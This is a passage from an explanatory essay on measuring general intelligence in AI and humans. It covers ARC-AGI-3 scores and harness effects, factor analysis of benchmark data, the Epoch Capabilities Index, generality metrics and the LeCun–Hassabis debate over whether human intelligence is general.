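| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% | Person: about $18; GPT-6 Astra: about $342 |

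The costs for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the September model that first came close to a perfect score. Its best run scored 99.9 percent and cost $18,817. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* counts 55 games in the set, so the run cost about $342 per game. People earned $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Paying by the energy used would widen the gap, since the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

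ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because its score depends on how much experience a system needs as well as whether it succeeds. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100 percent requires finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. In a run that scored 98.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure.

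The number of actions is only a rough measure of E, though. A single action can reveal a whole rule or nothing at all, and a model can do any amount of computing between actions.

### The same model with different software

The scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The alternative, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

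This can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 percent to 70.3 percent with the standard harness. On ARC Prize's main list, which uses the higher scores, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100 percent to 97.7 percent.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. With the standard harness, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Letting models keep their reasoning seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

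Other harnesses add more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 percent to 95 percent. If an agent is a rule for choosing actions, a model with a different harness is a different agent. Some of the new agent's skill comes from a strategy that the harness's developers supplied, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge.

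### Did o3 show skill or intelligence?

Pfister and Jud argue that o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 shows skill and not intelligence. They define a skill as the ability to reach a particular goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for unknown conditions. They consider an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge.

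They infer from the no free lunch theorems that such an agent has to assume that its world has regularities. The more it assumes, the more efficient it can be, but the fewer worlds its assumptions fit.

Pfister and Jud say the tasks in ARC-AGI-1 fit one specific set of assumptions. Every rule combines a few operations from a small, fixed list, and anyone can check a proposed rule against the example pairs before answering. If there are 50 operations, there are 6.25 million sequences of four, and a computer could try them all. Pfister and Jud think o3 did something similar, using an enormous amount of computation. Most real problems don't come with a list of operations, and people often can't test a solution before they have to act on it.

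The no free lunch theorems don't distinguish o3 from humans, who also depend on assumptions about the world. The conclusion rests on how narrow the test is and how o3 solved it. Trying many candidate rules doesn't lower a system's score in Chollet's formula, because the formula measures information, not computation. Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but said the test can't establish whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI).

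Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* provides some evidence on how far trial and error can go. Their program has no neural network and searches for combinations of built-in operations. It solved 13 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for $0.000035 each. Current language models score far higher, which suggests that choosing which rules to try matters a great deal. But the program ran for only 30 seconds of processor time per task, so a longer search might do better.

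The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3. Players get no example pairs and no stated goal, so they have to work out what the problem is, which Pfister and Jud consider the harder part of most problem-solving. Trying everything in the game would use up actions and lower the score, so GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is hard to explain by massive trial and error in the game. However, the games are predictable and have fixed goals, so once a model has worked out the rules, it can test any number of plans without acting.

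Prior knowledge is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rank these models against people. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, code and descriptions of games. Vakde trained a small network on nothing but ARC puzzles, and it solved 44 percent of the public tasks in the first version (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). GPT-6.2 is far more skilled than this network, but nobody can calculate which makes better use of its knowledge.

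A low AI score on a new version of ARC-AGI partly reflects how its designers choose tasks. ARC Prize uses the series to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, so the designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

High scores don't carry over to every other scope of tasks either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. ARC Prize is also "not claiming" that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

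## Whether test scores reveal one general ability or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains this pattern. If he was right, the weight given to each test should matter much less than in the earlier examples, because most tests would rank people in a similar order.

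A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in exact proportion, 0 if they have no such relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call a set of tests that all correlate positively a *positive manifold*, and have found this pattern in many cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

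### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that could produce the correlations. Here is an invented table for four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose general ability, *g*, and all test scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person's score on test *j* is λ*ⱼg* plus a part specific to that test and uncorrelated with *g*. Then λ*ⱼ*, the test's *loading*, is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are also uncorrelated with each other, two tests correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

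The correlations among three tests are then enough to find a loading. For vocabulary, λ² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory.

The fourth test lets us check whether a single factor can explain the correlations. If it can, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 have to be equal, and all three are 0.168. If vocabulary and arithmetic correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the first product would be 0.21, and those two tests would have to share something besides *g*. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the same one-factor model for AI benchmarks, along with a rival model in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and all the correlations between benchmarks are zero.

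A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that *g* accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, an average of 43.5 percent. In real human data, the average is usually 40 to 50 percent.

Many studies of AI use *principal component analysis* instead. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variance as possible, without separating what the tests share from what is specific to each. On the same table, the first component captures 57 percent. Other studies report a factor's share of the common variance alone, which would be 100 percent here because there is only one factor. One study may therefore report a higher percentage than another only because it used a different method.

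### Three ways to get the same table

The correlations don't show what causes them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy. Later researchers have suggested mental processing speed or a particular network of brain areas.

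In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can all correlate positively without a single underlying ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests then share about 25 processes, so their scores correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. Factor analysis will find a general factor that accounts for half the variance, although no process is used in every kind of thinking. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a similar, more recent theory.

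A third explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from math books. If two abilities start out unrelated and each then grows by a quarter of the other's starting level, they end up correlating at 0.47, which is roughly what psychologists find.

All three explanations are compatible with using *g* to summarize and predict people's scores, but they have different implications for a new kind of mind. If *g* is a single capacity, another mind might have more or less of it. If *g* comes from overlapping processes or from the way children develop, there is no particular reason to expect the scores of a machine that has other processes and did not develop as a child does to fit the same pattern.

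A strong *g* is compatible with having several distinct abilities. John Carroll's 1993 hierarchical model puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities account for the extra correlation between similar tests, like the 0.70 in the example. Ilić and Gignac describe a current version with about 16 broad abilities, including short-term memory, visual processing, and reading and writing. Someone with a high *g* can still be poor at several of these.

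### The same method applied to language models

Factor analysis needs many test-takers who differ, and until a few years ago there weren't enough capable AI systems. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. Both figures are higher than in humans.

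Part of the difference comes from the tests. Language models don't get tired, and many of these tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affected the scores much less. The tests were also similar to each other, and none was spatial. But human verbal tests are similar to each other too, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so Ilić and Gignac think there is a real general factor among the models. They call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or just achievement.

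An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found weaker evidence of a single general ability. It analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, accounted for only 33 percent of the common variance. The factors weren't independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modeling and 0.51 with reasoning.

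More recent studies mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor with 75 percent of the variance, and suggests that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026. (Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations.)

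| Study | Models with complete data | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance (principal component) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% of all variance (principal component) |

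The number of factors depends a good deal on the rule for counting them. Zhu keeps a factor only if it is larger than those usually found in a table of random numbers of the same size, and only one passes. Zhu also mentions Maimon and colleagues, who used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight. These results are compatible because one factor can be much larger than the others without being the only real one.

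A dimension too small to pass such a rule can still be useful. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used several principal components to predict how models would perform, including as agents. Zhu tested how well a model's scores on eleven benchmarks predict its score on a twelfth. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, a plain average of the other scores predicted 77 percent of the variance, and three factors predicted 81 percent. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, while the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

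In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance in models' benchmark scores and had a positive weight on every benchmark. The second component was of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced math. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

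Krakauer argues that specialization is growing. On four benchmarks, the first component fell from 92 percent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contained only four models, which can produce at most three components. The first component would therefore capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

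He also removes the first component and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between five benchmarks are negative, and that the average of all ten is −0.24. He takes this as a sign that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. But most of that average is a mathematical by-product. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition math and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, so they seem to share something beyond the general factor.

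### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Their formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

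Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one, and each scored 50 percent. A third model scored 88 percent on the easy test and 12 percent on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the third model's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one. The new model should score about 98 percent on the easy test.

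Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a more convenient scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, with no maximum.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, roughly tied according to Hong. The November 11 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra.

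The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues admit this is false but chose the formula for simplicity, and it fits most benchmarks fairly well. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software repair benchmark and worse on one about locating images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for some fields. A model with a math score of 170 does as well on math benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and 170 in math. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Epoch AI refits the whole index as data come in, so GPT-6 Astra's overall score could later be 169. Neither model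 dominates the other, and the overall index ranks them by trading one field off against another.

The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that distances on the index, like those on the IQ scale, come from modeling assumptions. Going from 150 to 160 need not be the same amount of progress as going from 160 to 170. This is a problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but less of a problem for ranking, which only needs the order.

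### Progress can look like a general ability

A strong factor can come from a shared cause that has nothing to do with how the abilities work. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Math | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 2 | 30 | 20 |
| New 1 | 70 | 80 |
| New 2 | 80 | 70 |

Among all four models, math and writing scores correlate at 0.92, so a single component captures 96 percent of the variance. Within each generation, the correlation is −1. The general factor therefore only separates new models from old ones and doesn't help in choosing between New 1 and New 2. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

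Several studies have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, which lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true drop could be zero. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

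So the general factor reflects more than progress over time. It could still reflect how much effort went into each model, because a company can release its flagship and its cheapest small model on the same day, and the two can score differently on every test.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them.

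Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding and computer use didn't make its models exceptional at advanced math. In such a world, one number can rank today's models well, but only while developers keep working on all abilities at once.

### What the choice of tests does to the factor

Factor analysis calculates the weight given to each test, but a researcher still chooses the tests. Suppose they give five verbal tests that correlate with each other at 0.6 and one spatial test that correlates with none of them. The first component captures 57 percent of the variance but gives the spatial test no weight. If five tests were spatial and one were verbal, with the same pattern of correlations, the supposedly general component would reflect only spatial ability.

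Among people, the choice of tests seems to matter little if the tests are varied. Krakauer cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which independently built test batteries gave versions of *g* that correlated above 0.95.

AI benchmarks provide some similar evidence. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If the general factor mainly reflected repeated testing of one subject, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

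But developers train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, so scores on those benchmarks may agree because every developer works on them. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, though, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Can the same scale measure people and machines?

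A general factor describes how the members of one population differ. In the invented table, a person 3 standard deviations above average in arithmetic should be about 1.7 above average in vocabulary. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than that person and has no vocabulary. The correlation still holds among people, but the calculator isn't part of that population.

An ability that everyone in a study shares contributes nothing to *g*, because it doesn't produce differences in their scores. For example, if everyone can recognize a cup from any angle, that ability won't affect *g*, but it could still be the main difference between people and some machine.

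Comparing two groups on the same scale requires what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, which means that members of both groups with the same level of the ability have the same expected score on each test. If the score is a baseline plus a loading times the ability, the tests must measure the same factors in both groups, with the same loadings and baselines. Equal loadings are enough to compare differences within each group, but comparing a member of one group with a member of the other also requires equal baselines.

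Suppose people score 50 + 10*g* on both arithmetic and vocabulary tests, where *g* is general ability in standard deviations from the human average, and a machine gets an extra 30 points in arithmetic whatever its *g*. A machine with *g* = 0 then scores 80 in arithmetic and 50 in vocabulary. Applying the human formula to these scores gives a *g* of 3 from arithmetic and 0 from vocabulary, which average to 1.5. Without the arithmetic test, the estimate would be 0, and with more tests like arithmetic, it would rise further above 1.5. Leaked test questions would have a similar effect.

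None of the factor analyses of language models described here included people, so none can establish invariance between models and people. The closest evidence, from Ilić and Gignac, is discouraging. They first tried a factor model with four broad abilities taken from human psychology, but it gave negative variances for two of them, which is impossible. They ended up with one extra factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

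The individual correlations don't fit the human categories either. Ilić and Gignac had classified HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a reasoning test. It correlated at only 0.45 with a quantitative reasoning test in the same category, but at 0.95 with a test they had classified as reading.

Krakauer tests whether the general factor stays the same as newer models join the data. On four benchmarks, each new model rotated the factor's weights by at most 0.57 degrees. After he added graduate-level science questions, a single model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the weights by 6.4 degrees. The test is fairly lenient because each sample contains all the models from the one before. It also compares language models only with each other.

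### Generality and capability are different things

A population can have a strong general factor even if none of its members is versatile. Conversely, a thousand identical copies of a very versatile agent would have no general factor, because they wouldn't differ.

In *AI Evaluation* (2016), Hernández-Orallo distinguishes tests of how well a system performs a particular task from tests of its abilities, meaning what it can do or learn to do. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), he and his colleagues separate how capable a single agent is from how general it is.

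They arrange tasks by difficulty and draw a curve of the share that the agent solves at each level. *Capability* is the area under the curve. *Generality* is high if the curve drops sharply, so that the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. If ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks solved at difficulty *h*, the spread of the curve is

√(2∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h* − (∫ψ(*h*)d*h*)²),

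and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Three agents can have the same capability and very different generality:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of all tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Unlike an average score, this shows that the third agent solves some extremely hard tasks but fails half of the easiest. People often describe current AI the same way.

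But the result depends on whose failures are used to measure difficulty. If the scale is based on human failures, a machine that can do advanced math but can't count objects in a picture will look like a specialist. On a scale based on the machine's failures, people might look like specialists instead. Scoring capability and generality separately also makes some pairs of agents incomparable again, because one can be more capable and the other more general.

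In his 2016 paper, Hernández-Orallo lists a cruder way to reward breadth, which is to score each agent by its worst result. In this reference's first table, that ranks agent B first with 0.3, ahead of A with 0.2 and C with 0.1, and nobody has to choose weights. The method only works for a limited set of environments. Some computable environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result across all computable environments is zero.

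### How much one number can predict

If one number exactly determined an agent's score on every test, and a higher number always meant higher scores, every weighting of the tests would rank agents the same way. Weights matter only because real agents depart from this pattern, and when the general factor is strong, the departures are fairly small.

Factor analysis avoids the no free lunch theorems by considering only agents that exist and tests that have been run. Legg and Hutter instead include all agents and give most of the weight to simple environments. An agent that can only play chess is as mathematically possible as a language model, but Epoch AI's data doesn't include one. Adding a few hundred chess programs and pocket calculators would probably leave the data without a strong general factor.

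For the models in the data, the single number also predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate take people. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62 percent.

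The number's reliability for a single comparison depends on how far apart the two agents are. Suppose the general factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance on every test, and the rest is independent and follows a bell curve. An agent that is 1 standard deviation ahead on the factor will beat the other on a given test 89 percent of the time. If the factor accounts for 45 percent, as in humans, the same agent will win 74 percent of the time.

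If the lead is only a tenth of a standard deviation, the first figure falls to 55 percent, barely better than chance. A general factor is therefore useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but much less useful for ranking the few at the top. To choose among those, someone who needs software written would do better to use the software engineering score.

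## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

A general factor describes differences between people, so it can't show whether human intelligence is general in any wider sense. In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers publicly disagreed about this. On a podcast, Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which computers play far better than people because people lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves.

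Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he called brains "extremely general" because, in theory, they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared them to Turing machines, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people invented chess in the first place.

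LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than this exchange suggests. In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that machines will without question match people in all domains one day, and that he objects only to the word "general". In a companion interview, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is much less than success at every possible problem. They disagree about whether the human range of abilities is wide or narrow, and the answer depends on what that range is compared with.

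In February 2026, LeCun and three coauthors made the full case for "narrow" in their paper on specialization.

### Losing at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, and the other is that people can specialize in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They respond to the first by pointing out that the average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They respond to the second by arguing that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that beat him easily aren't particularly hard to write. In their view, people adapt extremely well, but only to the kinds of tasks that mattered in human evolution.

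Chess is an odd example to use against the generality of human intelligence, because it shows that people reach a limited level at one task, while generality is about how many tasks they can do. A decathlete who loses every event to a specialist is still the more versatile athlete. Similarly, Carlsen can cook and hold a conversation, which the chess program that beats him can't do. Chess also didn't matter for survival when human brains evolved, so it's hard to see why people can learn it if they adapt only to what evolution prepared them for. Someone could reply that evolution prepared them for planning in general, but that would already make the range of tasks they can adapt to rather wide.

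The example does count against the claim that people can reach any level at any task, at least with their brains alone. LeCun remarks that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess, but people designed the gadget, and Hassabis counts the ability to build such tools as part of what makes the brain general. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly puts people with computers, and people in organizations, closer to general intelligence than individuals, although both have their own blind spots. The answer depends on whether tools count as part of the agent, as it does with the harnesses in the ARC tests.

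### What the theorem implies about specialists

According to LeCun, the no free lunch theorems mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is true if every possible task counts equally. For example, if a learner has to answer yes or no in 100 new cases, it gets at least 75 right for only about one in 3.5 million of the functions that fit the data it has seen.

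But that fraction is the same for every learner. A chess program, an octopus and a person would all do well on equally many functions, though not the same ones. So the theorem can't show that people are more specialized than anything else. It also doesn't imply that specialists outperform generalists, since their average performance across all functions is equal too.

Goldfeder and colleagues use a similar count in their reply to Hassabis. People can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, they write, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. The fraction is indeed tiny, as it would be for any physical system. With only 300 yes-or-no inputs, a table for an arbitrary function would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If being general required the ability to represent any function,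 nothing could be general, and calling people specialized would not distinguish them from anything else.

They also use the theorem to argue against existing definitions of AGI. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A definition that covers everything computable isn't feasible, they argue, because no algorithm is best for every problem. They reject the Legg–Hutter definition on similar grounds, arguing that no finite system could be strong in so many environments. But Legg and Hutter give every agent a score, with environments weighted unevenly, and don't require strength in all of them.

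Goldfeder and colleagues argue that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call something general that covers only some tasks. This argument relies on "general" meaning "universal", the reading Hassabis objected to. In ordinary use, the word can also describe something with a broad but limited scope, such as a general hospital.

### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues present another argument as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a separate argument. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks should do better at them. For example, 1,000 units of energy split evenly would provide 100 units for each of ten tasks, but only a thousandth of a unit for each of a million tasks.

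But a system does not have to divide its energy equally. It could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on forever. Every task would get some energy, and the first ten together would get 99.9 percent.

The argument also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Somebody who learns to add can solve infinitely many sums without spending energy on learning each one. Suppose that a task takes 100 units to learn, of which 90 go to skills that all the tasks require and 10 to the task itself. Ten specialists then need 1,000 units, but a single system that learns all ten tasks needs only 190. (For someone who cares about just one task, a specialist is still cheaper, at 100.)

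Tasks can also interfere with each other. If keeping each pair of tasks apart in the same system takes another 5 units, the single system needs 415 units for its ten tasks, which is still less than half of what the specialists need. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tasks. At 36 tasks, both approaches need 3,600 units, and beyond that the specialists need fewer. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for specialization depends on how much real tasks share and how much they interfere, which mathematics alone can't determine.

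### Does broad training help or hurt?

Much of Goldfeder and colleagues' evidence comes from outside AI. They cite biologists who hold that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, and they think competition puts similar pressure on companies. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs in evolved brains needn't limit AI. That seems right at least for the size of the system, since a company can add computers when it adds tasks, but an animal can't expand its brain that way.

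In machine learning, training a network on several tasks helps if the tasks share structure, but it can also make the network worse at some of them, a problem known as *negative transfer*. The tasks may together need more capacity than the network has, or they may require opposite changes to the same parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder on this problem.

Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Hassabis and Manyika, it learned from about 150,000 known structures, and within a year DeepMind had used it on all 200 million proteins known to science. AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but not how well a broader system with the same resources would have done.

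AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, is a partial test of whether breadth improves performance. It also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules that bind to proteins, and Josh Abramson and colleagues reported in 2024 that it beat many tools designed for just one of these kinds of interaction. But AlphaFold 3 had a new design too, so the extra breadth may not be the reason. It still covers only molecules, and nobody has shown that learning an unrelated task, such as folding laundry, would help a system predict protein structures.

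Results from the ARC puzzles support the same conclusion. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, did slightly better on ARC-AGI-2 than the winner of a competition for systems built to solve such puzzles. But competition entries run on limited computing power, so this comparison doesn't hold resources equal either. The positive correlations between AI benchmarks have the same weakness. A model with more resources can be better at everything even if, with fixed resources, every gain on one task means a loss on another.

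Many large models send each input to only some of their parameters, and different parts come to specialize. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an acknowledgment that uniform generality doesn't work. They add that a system asked to predict protein structures and fold laundry probably won't match a protein specialist unless it develops specialized parts of its own. They concede a lot with that exception, because a system of cooperating specialists still counts as one general agent.

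A broad learning method can also produce narrow players. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. A ranking of trained players would therefore include three specialists, while a ranking of learning methods would include one method that produced strong players in all three games. LeCun hopes for something similar in science. In LeCun and Manyika, he suggests training a generic model on data from many sources and then adjusting it with the small amount available from a particular experiment, so even he expects specialists to benefit from broad training.

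### Learning anything computable

The theorem implies that all agents are equally specialized. The comparison with Turing machines does little more to distinguish them, because it counts nearly every computer as equally general. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a supercomputer can. If this ability were enough for general intelligence, people would be no more generally intelligent than the home computer.

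Time matters as much as memory. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions before each move. A person could carry out the same steps with pencil and paper, but at one position a minute, each move would take 190 years. Hassabis gives the example of an average protein, which could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, too many to check one by one in the age of the universe. He accepts that limited time, memory and information make some specialization unavoidable. Goldfeder and colleagues, who doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, reply that these limits are what matters in practice, and they are right when it comes to comparing real agents.

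There is another problem, which more time and memory wouldn't solve. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but learning means finding the right program from data. It follows from Hilary Putnam's argument about predictors that if a computer could in principle imitate the way a person predicts, as Hassabis's comparison implies, then some sequence of 0s and 1s has a computable pattern that this person would never catch on to, even with unlimited time, memory and data. So brains can't learn everything computable just by observing it. The exception may not matter much, because the sequence comes from a program that contains a complete model of the person's predictions. In the interview, Hassabis says more cautiously that the brain can learn *almost* anything.

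Hassabis's better evidence is that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to develop science, telescopes and jets. AlphaFold is useful evidence too. It learned patterns from known proteins and can suggest a plausible structure for a new one within seconds, without trying out 10^300 shapes. Hassabis suspects that most natural systems have structure that a neural network can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, but a system that only has to deal with nature may seldom meet that case.

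The example of jets says more about civilization than about single brains, however. Nobody designed one without relying on centuries of other people's work.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

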